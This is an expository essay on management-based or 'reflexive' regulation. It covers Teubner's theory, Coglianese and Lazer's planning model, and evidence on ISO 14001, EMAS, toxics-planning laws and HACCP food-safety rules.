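# Regulating How Firms Manage Risk: Reflexive Law in Practice Before AI

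## What does it mean to regulate how a firm manages itself?

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the risks its work creates and to plan how to control them. In many schemes the firm must also carry out the plan and keep records that an outsider can check. The state imposes the duty and sets some criteria for an acceptable plan, and the firm works out the content. From the 1990s on, governments adopted such schemes for food, hazardous chemicals, workplaces and pollution, usually because rules prescribing equipment or results had worked badly or proved too hard to write. Scholars and lawmakers have since treated those schemes as models for regulating artificial intelligence.

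This approach has many names. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, listed "enforced self-regulation", "process-based" and "systems-based" standards, and "reflexive" regulation as labels for much the same thing. Other writers use "meta-regulation" to mean public oversight of a firm's own system of self-regulation. "Reflexive law" has the most developed theory of these labels, and that theory predates most of the schemes now called reflexive.

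### Teubner's proposal and Blankenburg's objection

Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law, coined the term "reflexive law" in 1983, as disenchantment with the regulatory state grew. *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between formal and substantive law. Formal law marks out areas in which private parties may do as they like, and a court applying it is indifferent to what they choose. Substantive law, which grew with the welfare state, aims at particular results and prescribes conduct to get them. Teubner thought another kind was emerging. Reflexive law shapes how an organisation reaches its decisions (who takes part, what they must consider, who holds which powers) but leaves the decisions to the organisation. He called the aim "regulated autonomy".

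In a contract dispute, a judge applying formal law asks only whether the parties met the general conditions for an agreement. Under substantive law, a legislature or court may set or alter the terms. Reflexive law is meant to shape the bargaining beforehand, by evening out the parties' power and making them take account of effects on outsiders, but it leaves the terms to them. Teubner saw something close to this in the law of collective bargaining between unions and employers. For companies, he wanted legal structures that would make a firm sensitive to the harm it causes outside the firm, so that effective internal controls could replace outside intervention.

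Teubner's reasons came from two German social theorists. Niklas Luhmann held that modern society has split into specialised spheres, such as the economy, science and politics, each too complex for the others to steer. A legislature that wants to dictate results across an industry needs a working model of that industry, and Teubner argued that the models required would soon exceed the knowledge available to any legal system. He took from Jürgen Habermas the idea that law can gain legitimacy from fair procedures of discussion and decision. Teubner called his result "merely hypothetical", said that it rested on speculative assumptions, and asked for strong empirical testing before anyone treated it as valid.

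The sociologist Erhard Blankenburg disputed this history the following year in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984). He argued that new procedures had repeatedly brought more substantive rules with them and had seldom displaced the old ones. He wrote that legislators have long regulated by procedure when they enter a field they do not yet understand, leaving the substance for later. Judges then develop the substance through precedent, because procedures give people grounds to contest decisions in court. The committees and supervising agencies that receive discretion also tend to use it to write detailed rules of their own.

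Blankenburg's best evidence, on German labour courts, came from Teubner's own chosen field. Germany created these courts in the 1920s as part of a wider "economic constitution" for industry. Studies found that most of their cases came from dismissed employees and ended in decisions about money, although the original aim was to prevent unjust dismissal. The courts did affect larger firms, where managers wrote more detailed internal rules to stay out of court. Blankenburg also doubted that participatory and advisory boards reliably make an organisation more responsive, since some merely absorb protest.

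Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, answered that he had never promised less law. He expected legalisation to continue but argued that its quality might change. He also denied that every rule about procedure is reflexive law. Procedure is as old as law, and he was asking which procedures suit organisations that the law cannot control from outside. He now called such organisations "autopoietic", a term from biology for systems that produce and reproduce their own elements. On that view, a statute can prompt a firm to regulate itself but cannot determine what the firm then does.

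The reply concedes most of Blankenburg's point about the amount of law, and it leaves Teubner's claim hard to test, because he gave no measure of the "quality" that was supposed to change. It does correct the misreading that a duty to write internal rules works as deregulation. Such a duty may well produce more rules in total, some from the state and many from the firm. Teubner later moderated his position further. Gaines (2002), in *Reflexive Law as a Legal Paradigm for Sustainable Development*, quotes him as holding that substantive legal norms "remain indispensable", although he wanted decentralised processes to generate them.

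### From legal theory to environmental rules

The American legal scholar Eric Orts applied the idea to pollution control in *Reflexive Environmental Law* (1995), which sorted the instruments of environmental policy by Teubner's three types. According to Ross and de Almeida's *Refining Reflexive Environmental Law by Nature and Nurture* (2024), Orts counted pollution taxes and tradeable permits as close to formal law, since they set a framework and leave firms to decide how much to abate and how. He classed detailed standards for equipment or emissions as substantive law. His model of a reflexive instrument was the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), under which firms collect and publish information about their environmental performance and an outside auditor checks it. Orts put Teubner's reasoning in practical terms, arguing that because regulators have limited knowledge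 and staff, the law should make firms learn about themselves.

Ross and de Almeida accept much of this but dispute the division between reflexive and traditional instruments. They argue that instruments labelled reflexive have proved just as open to capture by business interests, and to ossification, as traditional ones, and that traditional rules can also make firms rethink what they do. An American case described in Hirsch's *Green Business and the Importance of Reflexive Law* (2010) supports the second point. Prescriptive federal standards made hazardous waste so expensive to dispose of that many companies changed their raw materials and processes to avoid producing it, although no one had ordered them to review their production.

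Legislators did not generally draw on Teubner when they drafted reflexive laws. Gaines remarks that several familiar environmental laws had taken up reflexive approaches "unconsciously". His clearest example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of a proposed action but leaves them free to choose a harmful option. Gaines was writing in 2002, after thirty years of experience with the Act, which predates Teubner's theory by about a decade. Coglianese and Lazer likewise found that management-based schemes in different sectors and countries appeared to have arisen independently. Scholars later called many of them "reflexive". The success or failure of a particular scheme is therefore evidence about that kind of rule, and only indirectly about Teubner's account of how modern law develops.

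### Three rules for one factory

Coglianese and Lazer gave the approach a simpler basis that doesn't depend on a theory of society. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes.

A paint factory might store flammable solvents, mix them in open vats and vent the vapour through a stack. A technology-based rule intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing equipment or a method, for example a particular vapour-recovery unit on the stack. An inspector can check compliance by sight. But the rule applies whether or not the unit suits this factory, and it gives the owner no reason to look for something better, such as a paint that needs less solvent.

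A performance-based rule intervenes at the output stage. It might cap the kilograms of solvent vapour that the factory releases for each tonne of paint, and let the owner choose how to meet the cap. In practice, such a rule can still lead firms to adopt a particular technology. Hirsch explains that US regulators often derive an emission limit from the best technology available. Firms may legally meet the limit in other ways, but almost all install that technology, because if it falls short they can blame the regulators who picked it.

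A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. It requires the owner to trace where solvent enters, leaks and leaves, identify what could start a fire, write procedures for normal running and for emergencies, train staff, and record and correct departures from the procedures. It does not specify a recovery unit or a tonnage. The hope is that people who run the vats every day will find hazards and remedies that an official would miss, and that they will take rules they wrote themselves more seriously than rules from a ministry.

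One factory may need all three kinds of regulation. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators often combine instruments, because some parts of a problem may be easy to measure while others are not. For example, a regulator can use a meter on the factory's stack to enforce a cap on vapour, but no meter can measure the probability of an explosion.

### When planning is the right thing to regulate

That last difficulty leads to the first of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for preferring management-based rules, which is that the social result must be hard to measure. A performance standard is only as good as the regulator's ability to tell whether firms have met it. Serious accidents are rare, so a badly run paint factory can go years without a fire, and its record will look the same as a careful competitor's.

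The second condition is that firms differ widely or that their technology changes fast. A regulator can study a few factories, identify a good control and require it everywhere if the factories are alike and stay that way. But a single requirement will be too strict for some factories and too weak for others if they differ, and it will soon be out of date if their technology changes quickly.

A performance standard is workable if results are easy to measure, and a technology standard is workable if firms are similar and stable. The case for a duty to plan is strongest when neither condition holds. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat this as a strict rule, and they allow that good management may sometimes work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry.

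Hirsch adds a difficulty that they had left out. Before measuring anything, a regulator must know an industry well enough to set a realistic target. A target that is too lenient changes nothing, while one that is too strict imposes unrealistic burdens or leads to many exemptions. His example is 3M, whose pollution-prevention programme produced some 5,000 projects and cut pollution by 2.2 billion pounds. Even the chief executive, with all the company's information, could not have known beforehand which pollutants would fall or by how much, so an outside regulator could not have set the right target.

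The whole argument depends on firms generally being able to work out how to reduce a harm more easily than the government can, an assumption Coglianese and Lazer state openly. This is plausible for a paint maker and its vats. But if a firm understands its hazards little better than the regulator does, a duty to plan loses its main advantage over the alternatives. Even a firm that knows more than the regulator needs a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit, which is the subject of their model.

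### What a firm does when it must plan

The model treats the firm as making two decisions in turn, first whether to plan and then whether to carry out what the plan recommends. It has five quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows at the start.
- M is the firm's net payoff from implementing the plan. It can be negative, and the firm learns it only by planning.
- E(M) is the expected value of M, meaning the firm's average forecast of that payoff before it plans.
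- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not implementing.

An expected penalty is the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $50,000.

When the firm decides whether to implement its plan, it has already spent Cp on planning and cannot recover it. Implementing brings M and refusing costs P2, so the firm implements when M is greater than −P2. At the earlier decision, whether to plan at all, doing nothing costs P1, while planning costs Cp and brings E(M) on average. The firm therefore plans when E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1. If both penalties are zero, the firm plans when the expected payoff exceeds the cost of planning, and implements when the plan makes money.

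Whether a firm left alone would pass each test gives four cases, and each calls for a different legal duty.

| Would planning look worthwhile? | Would the plan then pay? | Duty the law needs to impose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | Yes: M > 0 | None |
| No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Planning only |
| Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | No: M < 0 | Implementation only |
| No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | No: M < 0 | Planning and implementation |

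When both answers are yes, firms will regulate themselves and the state can offer voluntary guidelines, which is the theory behind EMAS.

A duty to plan is enough when a firm would not look for improvements on its own but would adopt the ones it found. Suppose a study costs $150,000 and the owner expects it to yield $100,000. She will not commission it voluntarily. If the law requires the study and it finds a saving, she will take the saving because she has already paid for the study. Massachusetts built its toxics-reduction law on this logic, requiring firms to write plans but not to carry them out. This owner loses $50,000 on average, so the duty makes sense only if the public benefit is worth at least that much.

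The opposite happens when a firm plans because it hopes to save money, but finds a measure that would help its neighbours and cost it money. The state then needs P2, and the penalty has to exceed what the firm would lose by implementing the measure.

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is one where firms have too little reason either to make plans or to carry them out. They put food safety in this category because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, so a processor does not suffer the full consequences of its own carelessness.

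### How a duty to implement can backfire

The table suggests that a regulator could sometimes enforce implementation and let firms plan voluntarily. Coglianese and Lazer use an example to show why this is unstable. A firm believes that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves it $1 million and a 90% chance of revealing nothing worthwhile. Because the firm can drop a bad plan, only the good outcome counts, and E(M) is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. The firm plans if planning costs less than that.

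Now the regulator can make firms carry out the measures their planning uncovers. The firm still sees a 10% chance of saving $1 million, but it also sees a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public and being made to spend $2 million on it. That possibility lowers E(M) by $200,000, to minus $100,000. The firm now expects to lose money by planning, even if the planning itself costs nothing, so it does not plan. The public loses the measure the regulator hoped to compel, and the firm loses its chance of saving $1 million, along with any public benefit that would have come with it.

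A weak duty to implement may do no better. Suppose that planning costs $60,000 and that the expected penalty for refusing to implement is only $500,000. A firm that found the $2 million measure would refuse and accept the penalty. The risk of that penalty reduces the value of planning by $50,000, to $50,000, which is less than planning costs. The firm therefore doesn't plan, and it wouldn't have implemented the measure even if it had.

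A penalty for not planning can restore the firm's incentive to plan. With the full $2 million obligation and the same $60,000 planning cost, the penalty, P1, must exceed $160,000 before the firm prefers to plan. The regulator must also be able to tell a serious study from a perfunctory one, or the firm will escape the penalty by submitting a document that reports no hazards. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the regulator look at the firm's effort, such as whether it hired trained people and examined the causes of particular hazards.

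Some firms will plan in spite of all this, but they then have an incentive to hide what they find. The paint maker's engineers report that one old mixing line could ignite and that replacing it would cost $2 million. The company has to pay if the report goes into the official plan, but if it keeps the report to itself, it pays only if someone finds out. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only a firm's own experts can detect may be the easiest for it to hide.

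They conclude that a duty to implement needs at least some planning requirement beside it, if only to make the planning visible. The duty works only if the regulator can use inspections, prior approval or outside audits to examine the firm's data, judge whether the plan follows from them, and check that the firm carried it out. This demands a lot of an agency that turned to management-based rules because it could not measure results or keep up with the differences between firms.

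## Did environmental management and planning schemes reduce pollution?

Most of the evidence on whether firms pollute less when they manage the problem themselves comes from two voluntary schemes, EMAS and ISO 14001. ISO 14001 is a standard launched in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Both schemes require participating firms to run an environmental management system, a documented cycle of setting environmental aims, acting on them, checking the results and correcting faults. In the 1990s, fourteen American states made planning compulsory for plants that use toxic chemicals.

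### What a site does under ISO 14001 and EMAS

Under ISO 14001, a site first reviews its operations to find which ones significantly harm the environment. Managers then write an environmental policy, set measurable targets and decide who is responsible for each. They introduce controls, compare the results with the targets and the law, and run internal audits. Senior management reviews the findings, orders corrections and starts the cycle again. A firm may declare its own conformity, but ISO encourages it to hire an outside certifier to audit the system. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

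The standard sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash point out that a site with a poor legal record can join and keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. Sites also do not have to publish environmental data.

ISO published the current edition, ISO 14001:2026, on 15 April 2026. According to DNV, a certification company, the revisers aimed to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones. ISO describes a shift "from maintaining processes to delivering results". All the studies below concern earlier editions.

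EMAS requires more than ISO certification. According to guidance reproduced by Lexaris, a legal information service, a firm must prove it complies with environmental law, involve its employees and keep up an open dialogue with outsiders. It must also publish an environmental statement, have it validated and keep it up to date. An official body registers the firm once it has passed verification. The public statement is the most important addition because it lets people living near a plant compare this year's figures with last year's, whereas an ISO certificate shows them only that the management system passed an audit.

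Far fewer firms choose EMAS, the stricter scheme, than ISO 14001. EMAS had 4,450 registered organisations with 20,458 sites in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EMAS* (2026) page. ISO 14001 has more than 670,000 certified organisations worldwide, according to CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*, which cites ISO's 2024 survey.

### Why certified firms can look better without improving

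Suppose four of ten paint factories are well run and release 60 tonnes of solvent a year each, while the other six release 100 tonnes each. The four get certified, because it takes them little effort, and then change nothing. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that certified factories release 40% less solvent, even though certification did not reduce their emissions. This error is called a selection effect, and it arises when firms that join a scheme already differed from those that did not.

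Selection can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the four certified factories had angry neighbours and each released 120 tonnes before certification led them to cut this to 100. They now release the same amount as the uncertified factories, so the comparison shows no benefit, even though each certified factory has cut 20 tonnes.

Comparing changes over time is better than comparing levels, but it isn't always enough. A factory that was already cutting 5 tonnes a year before certification would probably have kept doing so without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the certified factories would have released without the scheme.

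### Legal compliance

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air law, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. The average was 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest.

To account for selection, the study modelled which facilities would join, using size, inspections, neighbourhood, state policy, and compliance and emissions in 1995 and 1996, and used the result to adjust the comparison. After the adjustment, certification reduced the share of time facilities spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

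Most of this effect comes from the statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted gap is only about one point. The model implies that, without certification, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance nearly a fifth of the time. That is possible, because facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time in the mid-1990s were more likely to seek certification than those with perfect records or those that were never in compliance.

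But the main version of the adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it joins ISO 14001, and no one can fully test this. Potoski and Prakash report that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the model relies on an assumed statistical distribution. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes that the facilities might have joined, and they do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if mandatory regulation were weaker.

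British evidence is less favourable. The Environment Agency's *Environmental Management Systems & Operator Performance* (2003) matched a survey of 843 industrial sites with inspectors' scores and enforcement records. Inspectors gave each site between 1 and 5 points on seven aspects of its performance, one of which was whether it had a recognised management system. Excluding that item, sites with no certified system averaged a total of 20.5 points, ISO sites 22.0 and EMAS sites 24.2. Certified sites did better on record-keeping, knowledge of their permits, maintenance, training and process operation.

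Certified sites did no better on incidents, complaints and breaches. The researchers also found no evidence that they were more or less likely to face enforcement action, although only 55 enforcement cases could be matched to sites in the survey. The incident score seems to reflect real differences in performance, because sites that had faced enforcement averaged 2.9, against 3.8 for all sites.

These results are consistent with paper compliance, where a firm has the required plans and records but has not changed its conduct as intended, though they do not prove it. EMAS sites ran slightly more hazardous processes than the others, so an equal incident score could hide some benefit. ISO sites showed no such difference in hazard.

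### Emissions and use of resources

In *The Effects of Environmental Management Systems on Swedish Manufacturing Firms' Environmental Performance*, Zobel (2010) compared 66 certified firms with 50 uncertified ones. The data came from annual reports that Swedish firms with environmental permits must file, which are more reliable than managers' opinions. All the certified firms were certified in 2000. To account for improvement already under way, Zobel compared each firm's rate of improvement before and after that year, adjusting for changes in production. A firm that cut its emissions by 10% in the three years before 2000 and by 15% in the three years after would score plus 5.

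Zobel found no statistically significant difference between certified and uncertified firms in any of six areas: air emissions, water emissions, resource use, energy use, waste and overall performance. However, the samples were small. The comparison of air emissions between 1997 and 2003 covered 35 certified firms and 23 uncertified ones. The rate of improvement fell by an average of 43 points in the certified group and rose by 6 points in the other, but individual firms varied so much that even this gap was not significant. A real benefit of 10 or 20 points could easily have gone undetected. The certified firms were also much larger, with an average of 329 employees against 69. The journal version, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016), mentions possible benefits for energy use and waste, but better results among uncertified firms for air emissions.

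In *Are EMS environmentally effective?*, Hertin, Berkhout and colleagues (2008) collected data on 274 companies and about 400 production sites in six European countries. They mostly measured pollution and resource use per unit of output, and ran three tests.

The few significant differences between companies with certified environmental management systems and their competitors were inconsistent. Fertiliser makers with certified systems released less nitrogen oxide per unit of sales than their competitors, but more hazardous waste and volatile organic compounds. A comparison of individual sites in the electricity and paper industries gave similarly weak and contradictory results.

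They also followed 24 sites before and after adoption, using 165 series of measurements. The trend improved after adoption in 60% of the series and worsened in 36%. These figures suggest a modest benefit, but the series are not independent because several came from each site. Fourteen sites improved on most measures, six worsened on most and four were evenly split. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, the other 20 sites would split at least as unevenly as 14 to six, in either direction, about one time in nine. The data also ended in 1998, only a few years after both schemes began, which left little time for slow improvements to appear.

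*Environmental management certification and environmental performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana, 2020) examined 414 verified public EMAS statements from Spanish organisations, covering about 6,700 indicators, and found a net improvement in only 48.27% of the indicators. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what EMAS caused, and the indicators might have been worse without it. The figure is still disappointing for a scheme whose stated objective is continual improvement.

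Other work is more positive. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies covering 182,926 companies and found a positive influence on environmental performance overall, stronger where firms had held their certificates for longer. Combining studies reduces the role of chance but does not remove a selection effect that many of them share.

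*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) followed 512 large multinationals from 2013 to 2022 and measured the share of each company's facilities that had ISO 14001 certificates. It controlled for the previous year's energy use. A rise of one percentage point in the certified share was associated with 0.179% less energy use per unit of output in the same year, and with 0.141% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy. Emissions apparently fell because companies used more renewable energy, since emissions per unit of fossil energy did not change significantly.

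The long-run estimate is much harder to believe. Energy use per unit of output changes so slowly that the model multiplies the same-year effect by about 29, which gives a 5.26% reduction for each percentage point of certification. If that held across the whole range, a company going from no certified facilities to full certification would eventually cut its energy use per unit of output by more than 99%. Simpler models, which left out the previous year's level, showed no significant effect on energy use. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* presents its results as associations, not causal effects.

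Comparisons of whole countries provide even weaker evidence. EVS (2026), Estonia's standards body, reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada on 83 countries. In that research, a 1% increase in certificates was associated with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. Countries whose firms seek certificates may have cleaner industries for other reasons.

### Why the findings differ

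Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. In a Swiss survey that Hertin and colleagues describe, 70% of 158 companies said their environmental management system had brought an improvement, usually a small one. Zobel warns that environmental managers often answer such surveys and have reasons to present their firm and their own work favourably.

Objective measures can also conflict, so whether a scheme appears to succeed may depend on which one a researcher uses. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* describes a study by Jeong and Lee of 2,690 South Korean plants, in which certification improved pollution results but reduced energy efficiency. Certified plants had installed more environmental equipment, which lowered their output per unit of energy.

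The choice of measure may also explain some of the difference between the American and British results. Potoski and Prakash counted breaches of a permit's procedural requirements as well as breaches involving pollutants. A management system should be good at preventing missed reports and lapsed paperwork, so certified facilities could improve their compliance without releasing less pollution. Their measure is still meaningful, because US regulators usually list a facility as out of compliance only after earlier warnings.

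The results also depend on which firms are studied, because a firm that already manages its pollution well has little to gain from a certificate. Hertin and colleagues cite work by Anton and others, who found that more comprehensive management systems were associated with lower toxic releases, especially in firms with poor past records. The sample used by Hertin and colleagues probably contained too many large companies and good performers, because such firms are more likely to publish data, and this would make a benefit harder to find.

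Certifiers may also differ in how strictly they audit. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits stop members from neglecting their commitments, and the managers and regulators they interviewed often said so. But the main studies recorded only whether a site was certified, or what share of a company's sites were, so a certificate from a lenient auditor counted the same as one from a strict auditor. If strict certification cut emissions by 10% and lenient certification did nothing, a sample split equally between them would show an average cut of 5%, which a small study could easily miss.

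### The relief that EMAS firms did not get

EMAS was supposed to offer firms regulatory relief in return for its extra demands. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1221/2009* (2009) called for stronger checks on legal compliance, partly so that member states could reduce the administrative burden on registered firms. In 2017, the Commission published a fitness check, a review of whether existing law still works, which found that uptake was low and the expected relief was missing.

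Some countries do offer registered companies regulatory relief. Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says they benefit from exemptions in energy, water, waste and pollution law. It also says the scheme still needs support for Germany to meet its target of 5,000 registered sites by 2030.

The British findings help explain why a regulator might hesitate to grant relief to certified firms. The Environment Agency commissioned its study while considering whether to take certification into account when deciding how closely to supervise a site. Good procedures would justify fewer visits if they led to fewer breaches, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Without evidence of better conduct, regulators cannot safely grant the relief that firms want before they accept the cost of EMAS.

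### Compulsory planning in American states

A compulsory scheme avoids some of these problems because firms do not choose whether to join. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act applies to firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, a firm must trace how the chemicals move through its facility, write a plan for using less of them and send planning reports to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan. The Act does not require the firm to carry out the plan, and neighbours cannot use the plan to press the firm to do so because it remains confidential.

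Massachusetts reported a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals, but the Act may not have caused all of it, because factories might have closed, moved or changed their products anyway. Emissions also fell by more than the national average in the New England states without such a law, which suggests that something else was reducing pollution across the region. The comparison is rough, since a factory can cut its emissions by fitting a filter and still use the same quantity of chemicals, but it is a good reason not to credit the Act with the whole fall.

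Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a much broader comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The study used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the laws with those that were not. It compared changes in each plant's releases, so a law would not look effective just because the state's factories had always been cleaner.

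The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants subject to the laws. These plants were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place. This is the kind of change the planning was meant to produce. A general decline in manufacturing could reduce releases, but it would not obviously lead more plants to change their processes.

This is better evidence for planning duties than the certification studies provide for voluntary systems, because the plants did not choose the laws. Some selection bias remains because states did choose them, and a state that adopts a planning law may also inspect more often or offer more technical help.

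Another weakness of the data is that plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register Bennear used. A plant that has just traced its chemicals for a compulsory plan may revise its estimates up or down even if its releases haven't changed. Plants also have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount, so a small drop in use can remove the chemical from the register, and the plant then appears to have stopped releasing it. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals.

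## Did compulsory hazard planning make food, chemical plants and workplaces safer?

Bennear could use yearly figures for each plant's toxic releases, but no similar register records how many people a food plant has made ill or how likely a chemical plant is to explode. Evaluations of compulsory hazard planning have therefore often examined whether firms had proper plans, so much less is known about whether fewer people were hurt.

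### Hazard planning on a cooked-meat line

US government inspectors traditionally checked meat by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The largest plants had to comply by January 1998 and the smallest by January 2000.

At a plant that cooks and slices ham, for example, staff draw a flow chart from the delivery of raw pork to the sealed packet and ask what could contaminate the meat at each step. Raw pork may carry Salmonella. Cooking kills the bacteria, so it is a critical control point, a step at which the plant can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The plant then chooses a critical limit for that step. It might require the centre of the thickest ham to reach 72°C, and it needs scientific evidence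 that this is hot enough.

A worker takes the temperature of every batch and records it with the time. If a batch reaches only 66°C, the plant must keep it off the market, find out why the oven fell short, fix the fault and take steps to stop it happening again. Other staff verify the system by testing the thermometer and reviewing the records. An inspector who was not there that day can later use the records to see what happened.

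The oven does not control every hazard. Listeria, another dangerous bacterium, can reach the ham from a dirty slicer after cooking, and many customers will eat the ham cold. A firm whose plan covered only the oven could keep perfect temperature records for years and miss this hazard. Every step after the hazard analysis depends on someone having identified the right hazards.

Some foods have no suitable control point. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which criticizes applying HACCP to the whole food industry, gives the example of raw oysters, because nothing in their processing reliably removes contamination. The paper reports that illnesses from oysters almost doubled by 2011 despite the rule.

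### Poor plans and missed violations

GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes USDA's in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001. Reviewers found significant violations at 44 plants, 42 of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. One plant relied on its employees' general knowledge and had no documents to support its conclusions. Another listed USDA's own inspections as its control for a biological hazard. At 15 of the 47 plants, the plan did not treat the bacterium that had prompted the review as a likely hazard.

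USDA chose the plants for these reviews because it suspected serious problems. Of the 47 plants, 31 had failed two consecutive sets of Salmonella tests, and most of the others had tested positive for Listeria or a dangerous strain of E. coli. Coglianese and Lazer cite the reviews as evidence of poor compliance with HACCP, but the figure of 44 out of 47 is weak evidence about ordinary plants.

In random samples of plants from three USDA districts, reviewers found that inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies at about 91% of the plants. A common deficiency was a hazard analysis without adequate supporting documents.

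In these years, a clean inspection record was weak evidence that a plant was controlling its hazards. GAO found that inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of the country's roughly 5,000 plants in fiscal year 2001, which surprised USDA officials. Inspectors could check that the ham plant had a limit of 72°C and kept to it, but USDA did not expect them to judge whether the limit was scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise.

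Seafood had similar problems under a separate HACCP rule from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Three years after the rule began, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. The FDA had also assumed that following HACCP would help firms meet existing hygiene standards, but *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) found no such improvement in the agency's inspection records. The threat of inspection made firms more likely to meet the hygiene standards, but its effect on HACCP compliance was not statistically significant. This may be because inspectors can spot a dirty floor more easily than a weak hazard analysis.

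### Less Salmonella, but not clearly less illness

Despite the poor plans, contamination seems to have fallen. In its early tests, USDA found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often than before HACCP, depending on the product. In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) summarised more than 650,000 samples from 2000 to 2018. They also found an overall reduction, although the trend varied between products and over time, and concluded that they could not identify the causes from the data.

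USDA collected these samples to check individual plants, and they have limits even as a measure of contamination. According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?*, a committee found that the samples did not meet several requirements for a valid estimate of national prevalence. A change in sampling policy in 2006 also made comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

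As well as HACCP plans, USDA's 1996 rule required written hygiene procedures, made slaughter plants test for E. coli and set limits for Salmonella. Under the limits, no more than 1% of the steer carcasses in a set of tests could carry Salmonella. A plant at risk of failing had a strong reason to clean up, however good or bad its HACCP plan was.

The physical controls in slaughter plants almost certainly work. *FSIS Poultry Exploratory Sampling Program Report* (Boynton, Haro and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,660 pairs of chicken carcasses. Each pair came from the same flock, with one carcass sampled early in processing and the other after chilling. Salmonella was found on 62.6% of the early carcasses and 5.0% of the chilled ones. But every plant was subject to HACCP, so the study cannot measure how many would have used the same controls without it.

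The evidence on illness is weaker. Infections from seven bacteria tracked by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001, but that figure covers all foods. Boynton and colleagues report that Salmonella on US poultry has halved since USDA introduced its limits, while the rate of illness attributed to poultry has stayed about the same. This may be because the tests count every type of Salmonella equally, although some types make people ill far more often than others.

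Outbreak records are no clearer. In *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model*, Bazaco, Batz and colleagues (2026) estimated that Salmonella outbreaks from meat and poultry caused about 318 more illnesses a year in 2014–2018 than in 1998–2003. Genome sequencing may explain some of the increase, because it helps investigators connect cases they would once have missed. Listeria illnesses from meat and poultry fell by about 32 a year, but the plausible range for that drop was 5 to 1,275. The study also begins in 1998, when large plants were already adopting HACCP, so it lacks a true pre-HACCP baseline.

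The best evidence that a HACCP rule reduced harm comes from fruit juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They applied a difference-in-differences method to illness data from 1998 to 2008, subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in juice illnesses.

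Unlike the meat figures, this estimate has a counterfactual, but it measures the effect of the whole rule. Besides HACCP, the rule required processors to cut the most resistant pathogens in juice 100,000-fold. According to an industry statement in the trade publication Just Food, this would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment. Much of the benefit may have come from that performance standard, with HACCP mainly ensuring that firms met it.

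### Planning for chemical accidents

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US regulators then looked for new ways to prevent chemical disasters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule on process safety management in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its risk management rule, to protect people outside the plant. The two rules overlap so much that a firm can use one management system to satisfy both.

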